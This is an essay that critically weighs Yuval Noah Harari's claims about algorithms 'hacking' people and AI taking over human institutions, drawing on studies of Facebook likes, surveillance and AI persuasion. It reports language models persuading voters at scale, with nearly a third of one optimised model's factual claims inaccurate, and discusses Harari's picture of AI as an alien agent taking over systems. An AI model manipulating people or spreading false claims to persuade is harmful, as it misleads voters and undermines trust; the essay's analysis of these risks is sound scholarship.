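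People hand decisions to algorithms willingly, so no secret or trick is needed. At the Carnegie Council, Harari gave the example of a driver who ignores Google Maps, gets stuck in traffic and follows its advice the next time. He argued that the algorithm only has to be better than the average person, not perfect, and that people make terrible mistakes about whom to marry and what to study.

The low bar is a good reply to the objection that machines make mistakes too. But drivers learn to trust Google Maps because they find out within the hour whether it was right. Nobody can check advice about whom to marry by seeing how a different marriage would have turned out. Harari's mechanism therefore explains trust in algorithms for frequent decisions better than for important ones. People now ask chatbots about careers and relationships, so perhaps they need less proof than he supposed.

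### The Facebook-likes study

Harari's main evidence in *Homo Deus* that machines can know people well is a study by Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell, which the journal PNAS published in January 2015. The study had 86,220 volunteers, whom Stillwell had recruited through Facebook, according to Cambridge Judge Business School. The volunteers rated themselves on a 100-item questionnaire about five broad traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Friends and relatives judged them on a 10-item version. A statistical model learned which Facebook likes went with which scores, then estimated people's traits from their likes alone.

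The Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that with 10 likes, the model judged personality more accurately than a work colleague did. It needed 70 likes to beat a friend or roommate, 150 to beat a family member and 300 to beat a spouse. The average user had about 227 likes. Overall, the model had a real but modest advantage. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.56 with the volunteers' own ratings, against 0.49 for the human judges, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

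Harari writes in *Homo Deus* that Facebook commissioned the study, but researchers at Cambridge and Stanford carried it out with their own model. He also overstates its findings when he concludes that 300 likes let an algorithm predict a person's opinions and desires better than a husband or wife could, because the comparison with spouses was about personality scores.

Youyou and colleagues measured accuracy against what the volunteers said about themselves, so this test could not show that the model described people more accurately than they described themselves. But they reported that scores based on likes predicted some outcomes, such as drug use and political attitudes, better than self-rated personality did. This is the paper's best support for Harari, though some of it is unsurprising, since a person's likes may include politicians.

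Later research found weaker links. Danny Azucar, Davide Marengo and Michele Settanni pooled studies of this kind in 2018 and found average correlations between 0.29 for agreeableness and 0.40 for extraversion. The original result also fits poorly with Harari's formula. The model used no biology, so the formula's product should be zero. The model also needed thirty times as many likes to beat a spouse as to beat a colleague, so its accuracy rose far more slowly than the amount of data it used.

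Even perfect prediction of people's choices would not give a company control over them. Suppose an algorithm correctly predicts that 900 of 1,000 shoppers will buy Coke without seeing an advertisement. The advertisement can win over at most the other 100. To find out whether it does, the company has to show it to some shoppers at random, withhold it from others and compare their purchases. Large platforms can run such experiments constantly, and this may be a more practical way to manipulate people than reading their minds.

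In 2017 Sandra Matz, working with Kosinski, Stillwell and Gideon Nave, tried to measure the effect of matching advertisements to personality. In one campaign they showed advertisements for a beauty retailer to about 3.1 million women on Facebook, some in a style meant for extraverts and some in one meant for introverts. Women who saw the style that matched their personality were about 50 per cent more likely to buy, but the whole campaign produced only 390 purchases. Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected that Facebook's own software had influenced who saw which advertisement, so the groups might have differed from the start.

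Votes are probably harder to influence than shopping. In 2017 Harari imagined Facebook deciding an American election by finding 100,000 undecided voters in Pennsylvania and working out what to say to each of them. He stressed that this was hypothetical. Facebook's data might identify those voters, but it would not show which words would persuade them. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments in 2018 and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on which candidate people chose in American general elections. Those campaigns did not have a machine that could hold a long private conversation with every voter, so the finding is weak evidence about the chatbots of 2023.

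### Can a bracelet read a mind?

One of Harari's recurring examples is a biometric bracelet. In the 2017 talk, a North Korean wearing one walks into a room and sees a picture of Kim Il-sung, and the bracelet detects his anger from his blood pressure. In the Atlantic essay, the bracelet also monitors brain activity, and the person is in the gulag the next day. In the version Harari gave at Davos in 2020, the citizen claps and smiles during the leader's speech, but the bracelet still detects the anger.

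Narayanan argues that no such device could work as described, because the same bodily signal can accompany many different feelings. For example, "an old enemy, a new lover, and caffeine" can all make the heart beat harder. She extends the point to faces, citing the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who denies that facial movements have a fixed emotional meaning. The objection applies to the Kindle example as well as the bracelet.

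The best reply is that a real system would use context as well as the pulse. It would have data on when the leader was speaking, and it could compare a citizen's reactions to hundreds of speeches with their reactions to football and coffee. Context reduces the ambiguity but cannot remove it, since a terrified loyalist and a furious dissident may still produce similar readings.

Narayanan also rejects the idea behind the bracelet, that organisms are algorithms, because living things change their surroundings as well as process data from them. When beavers build a dam, for example, every other animal nearby has to live with a lake. She concludes that algorithms will find it nearly impossible to predict whom people will love, how well they will do at a job or whether they will commit a crime. A large test in 2020 gave her conclusion some support. Matthew Salganik and colleagues gave 160 teams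 thousands of facts about each of several thousand American families and asked them to predict outcomes such as a child's school grades. The best models did only slightly better than a simple one with four variables.

Harari can answer that a machine only has to do better than people, and that a changing environment makes prediction harder for people too. If he gave up the slogan, he would have no general argument that machines must eventually match human judgement, but a company could still forecast some behaviour from what similar people did before. Even if he kept it, the slogan would not be enough by itself. The physicist Gleiser (2018), in *Biometric Data and the Rise of Digital Dictatorship*, thought it highly implausible that anyone could monitor some 85 billion neurons and trillions of synapses, but added that governments and corporations could do a lot of damage without that much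 detail.

Narayanan's most practical worry is that Harari may help the technology he fears. If people believe that algorithms know them better than they know themselves, they may accept an algorithm's assessment of whether they are employable or dangerous, even when it is wrong. Harari could fairly say that he is warning against relying on machines in this way, but a warning that exaggerates what machines can do also encourages people to trust them.

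### The man who wrote "good morning"

Harari describes a case in which a machine translation error led to an arrest. In October 2017 a Palestinian labourer in the West Bank posted on Facebook a picture of himself next to a bulldozer, with the Arabic for "good morning". Facebook's software mistranslated the greeting as "hurt them". Israeli security forces suspected that he planned to run people over and arrested him, then released him once they realised the mistake. The newspaper Haaretz reported at the time that no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest.

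Harari calls the West Bank a working prototype of total surveillance. He says algorithms search phone calls, posts and drone footage for anything unusual, which lets Israel control about 2.5 million Palestinians with surprisingly few soldiers. In the 2017 talk he imagined a man who waters his olive grove every day and attracts attention the first time he does something else.

The man lost his freedom because the software mistranslated a greeting and the state, which had the power to arrest him, acted on the translation. None of this requires a system that understands people better than they understand themselves. Harari could reply that this is a primitive version and that greater accuracy would tighten control. It might, but mistakes can also help a regime that wants people to be afraid, because nobody can be sure which innocent phrase will get them arrested. The case strongly supports his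 fear of surveillance but only weakly supports his theory of hacking, since the power to coerce came from the soldiers.

### If free will is a myth, what is hacking?

In *The Myth of Freedom*, a Guardian essay of 14 September 2018, Harari calls free will "a myth inherited from Christian theology". He says theologians needed the idea to explain why God is right to punish sinners (Harari, 2018). He accepts that people have a will and make choices, but denies that these are independent of biology and circumstances.

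This makes it harder to say what is wrong with hacking. In the Coke example, Harari says he believed he had chosen freely when in fact someone had hacked him. By his own account, though, buying Pepsi would not have been a free choice either. Parents, priests and ordinary advertisements also shape what people want, and nobody chooses all of these influences.

In the WIRED conversation, Harari answered that the difference is one of degree. He said people could be hacked to some extent a century ago, but the key is whether somebody else understands you better than you understand yourself. That cannot be the whole answer, because Thompson's introduction to the conversation begins with a mother who knows more about her two-year-old than the child does, and that alone would not make her a hacker.

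Harris pointed out that a lawyer or a doctor also learns a person's weaknesses, but has a legal duty to use that knowledge in the person's interest. He compared Facebook to a priest who hears two billion confessions and makes his living by selling access to the confession booth. On this view, using close knowledge of people to exploit them is hacking, especially if they cannot see it happening.

That distinction does not depend on whether free will exists. Many philosophers are compatibilists, who hold that a choice can have causes and still be free if it comes from the person's own reasons. They can say that a voter who hears a good argument is freer than one whose fears a campaign has secretly exploited, even though both votes have causes. Harari could accept this without giving up any of his warning about manipulation.

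Harari has a tactical reason for attacking free will instead. "The easiest people to manipulate are the people who believe in free will", he said at Stanford, because they think nobody can manipulate them. This psychological claim is plausible and testable, but he offered no evidence for it.

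## How the two ideas were joined, and what changed between 2018 and 2023

Harari described individual people as having an operating system before he said the same of civilisation. In the chapter on education in *21 Lessons for the 21st Century*, he warned that Coca-Cola, Amazon, Baidu and the government were racing to hack "you and your organic operating system". The phrase fit his belief that organisms are algorithms, as did his advice to readers to get to know themselves before the algorithms did.

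By April 2023, when he wrote in The Economist, Harari was describing language as the operating system of "our civilisation". He still used the word "hack", but with a different meaning. In 2018 he had defined hacking people as understanding them well enough to predict what they would do. Learning to write well does not give anyone that kind of understanding of a civilisation. In 2023 the word is closer to its ordinary computing sense of getting into a system and being able to alter it.

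The comparison with computers is misleading here. Someone who breaks into a computer's operating system gains powers that ordinary users lack, such as reading every file or locking out the owner. Mastering a language gives no such privilege, since every fluent adult has done it. In the Montreux talk, Harari says that AI is "seizing the master key" to institutions "from banks to temples", because people use language to give instructions to their bank. But a bank also checks who is giving the instruction. A machine might get past that check by faking a customer's voice, or it might find a loophole in a contract, and Harari lists both abilities. But then the damage comes as much from impersonation or a badly drafted contract as from fluency.

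Harari never gave up the older sense of the operating-system metaphor. In May 2026 he told a podcast host, in *Yuval Noah Harari on Donald Trump's Core Delusion* (Klein, 2026), that companies making AI companions work on the principle "Hack the operating system of humans". He said social media had already done this by exploiting a habit that people evolved on the savannah, where anyone who failed to drop everything and look at a snake might die, and that on Instagram they see "snake, snake, snake". The metaphor now covers both a person's instincts and a culture's language, and Harari moves between them without explaining how control of one gives control of the other.

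### From obedient bots to an alien intelligence

The closest forerunner of the 2023 argument is Harari's October 2018 essay in The Atlantic. He predicted bots that would "identify our deepest fears, hatreds, and cravings and use them against us" to sell people a product, a politician or an ideology. Once somebody could do this "reliably, cheaply, and at scale", he wrote, democratic politics would turn into "an emotional puppet show".

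| | Harari, The Atlantic, 2018 | Harari, Montreux, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What AI is | A tool that "will probably always obey its human masters" | "an alien intelligence" |
| How it reaches a person | A bracelet that monitors "blood pressure and brain activity" | "the power of intimacy" |
| What it does with ideas | Sells them "at the behest of a human elite" | "It can create a new culture." |
| What democracy is | A system that distributes "the power to process information" | "a conversation between many people about what to do" |

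In 2018 Harari wrote that people should fear AI because it would obey and never rebel, and so would help the powerful become more powerful. He proposed regulating who owns data. In Montreux in 2023 he asked governments to "regulate AI before it regulates us", which makes sense only if AI might act for itself. But he was still concerned about a human elite, and warned that the people and companies who control AI oracles would become extremely powerful.

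He has since put more emphasis on AI as something alien. He told Gardels, in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, that AI is "not a tool, but an alien agent". He told Klein that AI, unlike an atomic bomb, can decide whom to bomb. He also compared AIs to a wave of immigrants who would at first be loyal only to the United States or China, and later perhaps only to themselves. Klein objected that human immigrants come because they want to, while the most powerful people in society are bringing the AIs in. Harari replied "Exactly", which was a large concession because it means that the elite of 2018 is still making the most important decisions, at least for now.

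The shift from body data to intimacy is partly a change in how the machine collects information. A bracelet takes readings from people who may be trying to hide what they feel, whereas a chatbot gets people to tell it. Harari still thinks knowing a person matters, but the bot in his Montreux talk needs no biological knowledge, one of the three factors in his 2020 formula.

The bots of 2018 promoted an ideology that someone else had to supply. In Montreux, Harari contrasted AI with the printing press, which can spread a book but "cannot create a new book". He expected AI to imitate human culture for its first few years and then to go where no human had gone. *Sapiens* had explained how stories hold institutions together, and the later work had explained how machines might influence individuals. Harari now joined the two ideas, because a machine that could both write stories and target them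 at individuals seemed able to shape institutions as well as people.

His account of democracy changed just as much. In the Atlantic essay, the Soviet economy fell behind because nobody in Moscow could process all the information that central planning required. AI might remove that handicap, since machine learning improves with more data. A regime that put complete records on a billion people into one database would get better algorithms than a democracy with partial records on a million. On this view, AI harms democracies by helping their rivals make good decisions, which it could do even if public debate in the democracies were excellent. Harari's 2023 argument is instead that AI harms democracies by ruining that debate.

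Both dangers could be real, but they call for different defences. In 2026 Harari also pointed out a difficulty for the dictators. The makers of a Russian AI would have to train it to say that Russia has free speech because the constitution guarantees it, without making it lie about everything else. He thought a regime could manage this for a few subjects but would get "a very crappy A.I." if it tried to do so for many.

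### Was the bracelet ever necessary?

Fox's *Review of "Nexus"* quotes Harari repeating his point about prophets and brain implants in *Nexus* (2024), his history of information networks. But the point also counts against his example of the biometric bracelet. The French stopped believing in the divine right of kings, one of Harari's examples in *Sapiens*, without anyone collecting biometric data on them. If stories were enough to rule people for thousands of years, rulers never needed such data, and much of what Harari wrote about hacking between 2017 and 2020 describes an optional addition to them.

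Harari could reasonably answer that prophets are inefficient. Most would-be prophets fail, and even the successful ones win over some listeners and lose others without knowing why. Data might make manipulation dependable, which is what he meant by "reliably" in the Atlantic essay. Researchers can test a version of this answer by measuring how much more persuasive a machine becomes when it has information about its listener.

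Salvi, Horta Ribeiro, Gallotti and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They had 900 Americans hold short online debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. The opponent was either another person or GPT-4, and in half the conditions the opponent received basic facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition before and after the debate. When GPT-4 had the personal facts, the odds that participants would end up agreeing more with their opponent were 81 per cent higher than when they faced a human who lacked them. When the two were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 with the facts was more persuasive 64 per cent of the time. Without the facts, GPT-4 had no statistically clear advantage, and human debaters gained nothing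 from having them.

This seems to support Harari's 2018 argument, though a line of census data reveals far less about a person than a brain scan would. But Salvi and colleagues spread their 900 participants over twelve conditions, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 81 per cent figure is wide, running from 26 to 161. Their main result also compares a machine that had this information with a human who did not, so it does not show how much the information helped the machine.

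*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) had a far larger sample of 76,977 people in Britain across three experiments. Participants discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models and rated their agreement on a scale from 0 to 100. A conversation with a model moved opinion about three points further, or 41 to 52 per cent more, than a short written message on the same issue. Personalisation added less than half a point on average. Extra training for persuasiveness raised the effect by as much as 51 per cent, and the choice of instructions by as much as 27 per cent.

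The most effective instruction was to give the person as much information as possible. It worked better than telling stories or "deep canvassing", in which the persuader first draws out people's own views and experiences. When Hackenburg and colleagues combined everything that worked, the model moved people by 16 points on average, and moved those who initially disagreed by 26. Nearly a third of its factual claims were inaccurate.

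The British result deserves more weight on personalisation, because the study had many more participants and compared models with and without personal data. It does not show that knowing people is useless, since even a model that starts with no profile can read a person's replies and answer them. That may be one reason why conversation persuades better than a fixed message. Learning about people through conversation fits the bot Harari described in Montreux much better than it fits the bracelet. But the models persuaded people mostly by rapidly supplying claims, true and false, whereas he had credited machines with exploiting fears, telling stories and becoming people's friends.

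Harari has a fair reply on friendship. He told Klein that an article may not change someone's mind, but a best friend who drops hints for weeks or months might. The British experiments could not test that, because their conversations lasted about nine minutes, but they did test whether the effect lasts. After a month, 36 to 42 per cent of it remained, so a shift of ten points would have shrunk to about four.

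Chatbots can also influence people's choice of candidate, which ordinary campaigning in American general elections hardly affects. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had 2,306 Americans talk to a chatbot before the 2024 presidential election. A bot that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one that argued for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland the effects on opposition voters were around ten points. Here too the bots became much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts.

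Machines can also change opinions without writing anything. In *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and colleagues (2026) assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched to the algorithm became more conservative on several issues, including the war in Ukraine, but their party loyalties stayed the same. Switching the algorithm off did not reverse the change, perhaps because people had started following new accounts. So Harari was right to worry about algorithms that only select what people see, and the ability to write adds to an influence that machines already had.

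Changing people's opinions in an experiment is not the same as changing an institution. The researchers recruited their participants and put them in front of the machine, which a political party cannot do with a whole electorate. Nobody argued the opposing side. Most institutions also do not respond to opinion in small steps. If everyone in a country rated its central bank four points lower, its banknotes would still buy the same amount of bread. Elections are the main exception, because a few thousand votes can decide who governs, but even then the voters change the government and leave the institution of elections as it was.

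A shared fiction collapses only when many people abandon it together, and Harari admits that how this happens is poorly understood. Asked how enemies such as the Catholics and Protestants of Germany came to live in peace, he said that people let go of their stories under conditions "that we don't really know how to create". It is therefore too early to say that a machine can create those conditions.

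### An edited *Sapiens*

Some later changes to *Sapiens* fit the new argument and may have come from it. For the tenth-anniversary edition of 2024, Harari wrote a new afterword and revised parts of the text, including some uses of the word "language". The earlier version of chapter 2 says of human speech that "It was not the first language", because "Every animal has some kind of language." In the revised wording, every animal "knows how to communicate", and the "vocal languages" of monkeys and apes have become "vocal signs". An online sample of the edition contains both versions, with the old and new sentences printed over each other. The Spanish translation has the older one: "Cada animal tiene algún tipo de lenguaje." The timeline at the front used to date the emergence of "fictive language" to 70,000 years ago, and it now lists the "Emergence of storytelling" instead.

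If bees and monkeys have languages, language alone cannot set human culture apart. In the original *Sapiens*, only talk about things that do not exist did so. By 2023 Harari was calling language itself the operating system of every human culture, a claim that reads more naturally if animals have only signs. He may have changed "languages" to "signs" simply because many linguists object to calling monkey calls a language. The change does not affect his account of Peugeot or money.

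He has also become more careful about "fiction". He told Klein that he uses the word to mean something "not objective" that people invented. He now distinguishes fictions that are openly presented as human inventions from those whose human origin is hidden. The American constitution begins with "We the people" and includes a procedure for amending it, while the Ten Commandments, which take slavery for granted, begin with God and have no such procedure. Because people can correct liberal institutions, Harari has a better reason to defend them than he had in *Sapiens*, where human rights and guardian spirits seemed to be on the same footing.

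### Realities made by computers

Harari (2024) makes the largest change to his old ideas in *Nexus*. He had said that money, gods and nations exist in a network of human minds. He now adds "inter-computer realities", which exist in a network of communicating computers and can affect the world outside it as money does. In the phone game *Pokémon Go*, for example, players' phones show a creature at the same spot in a park, and crowds go there to catch it, though the naked eye sees nothing there. A website's rank on Google is a more serious case, since a business can fail when its rank drops.

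This offers a way around the problem that fluent text does not make people believe anything. A bank's software can refuse someone a loan because of a score from other software, and neither the customer nor the bank clerk has to believe a story about the score. The machine's power comes from the decisions people have handed over to it. This kind of power does not require hacking anyone, and it is closer to that of the algorithm that owns a transport empire in *Homo Deus* than to that of the scripture-writing AI of 2023.

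Finance has become Harari's main example. In the Klein interview he predicts that AI will build a financial system too complicated for any human to understand, including presidents and central bankers. He recalls the collateralised debt obligations of the 2000s, bundles of loans that a few mathematicians devised and hardly any politicians understood. They made people billions until the system crashed. He says that with AI, people will be like a horse at a market that sees one man hand another a shiny disc but doesn't know it has just been sold.

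The debt obligations are good evidence that the people who are supposed to supervise an institution can fail to understand it. The horse is a worse comparison, because a financial system does not need horses to accept money, but it does need bakers and landlords to accept it, and they can refuse. Most people do not understand how banks create money today, but money keeps its value partly because they accept it as payment. Machines could trade among themselves in tokens that no human wanted, but they could use those tokens to buy bread only from a baker who accepted them.

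At Davos in January 2026, Harari said that AI would take over anything made of words. Four months later he went further and told Klein that AI is "language liberating itself" from human control. In *Sapiens*, people used language to create shared beliefs, which then influenced how they acted. In the newer claim, language itself seems to act without anyone believing anything. Since Harari also says there is no evidence that AI feels or believes anything, whatever AIs build among themselves would not be a shared fiction in his original sense. It would become one only when people began to believe in it, and they would still need a reason to believe.
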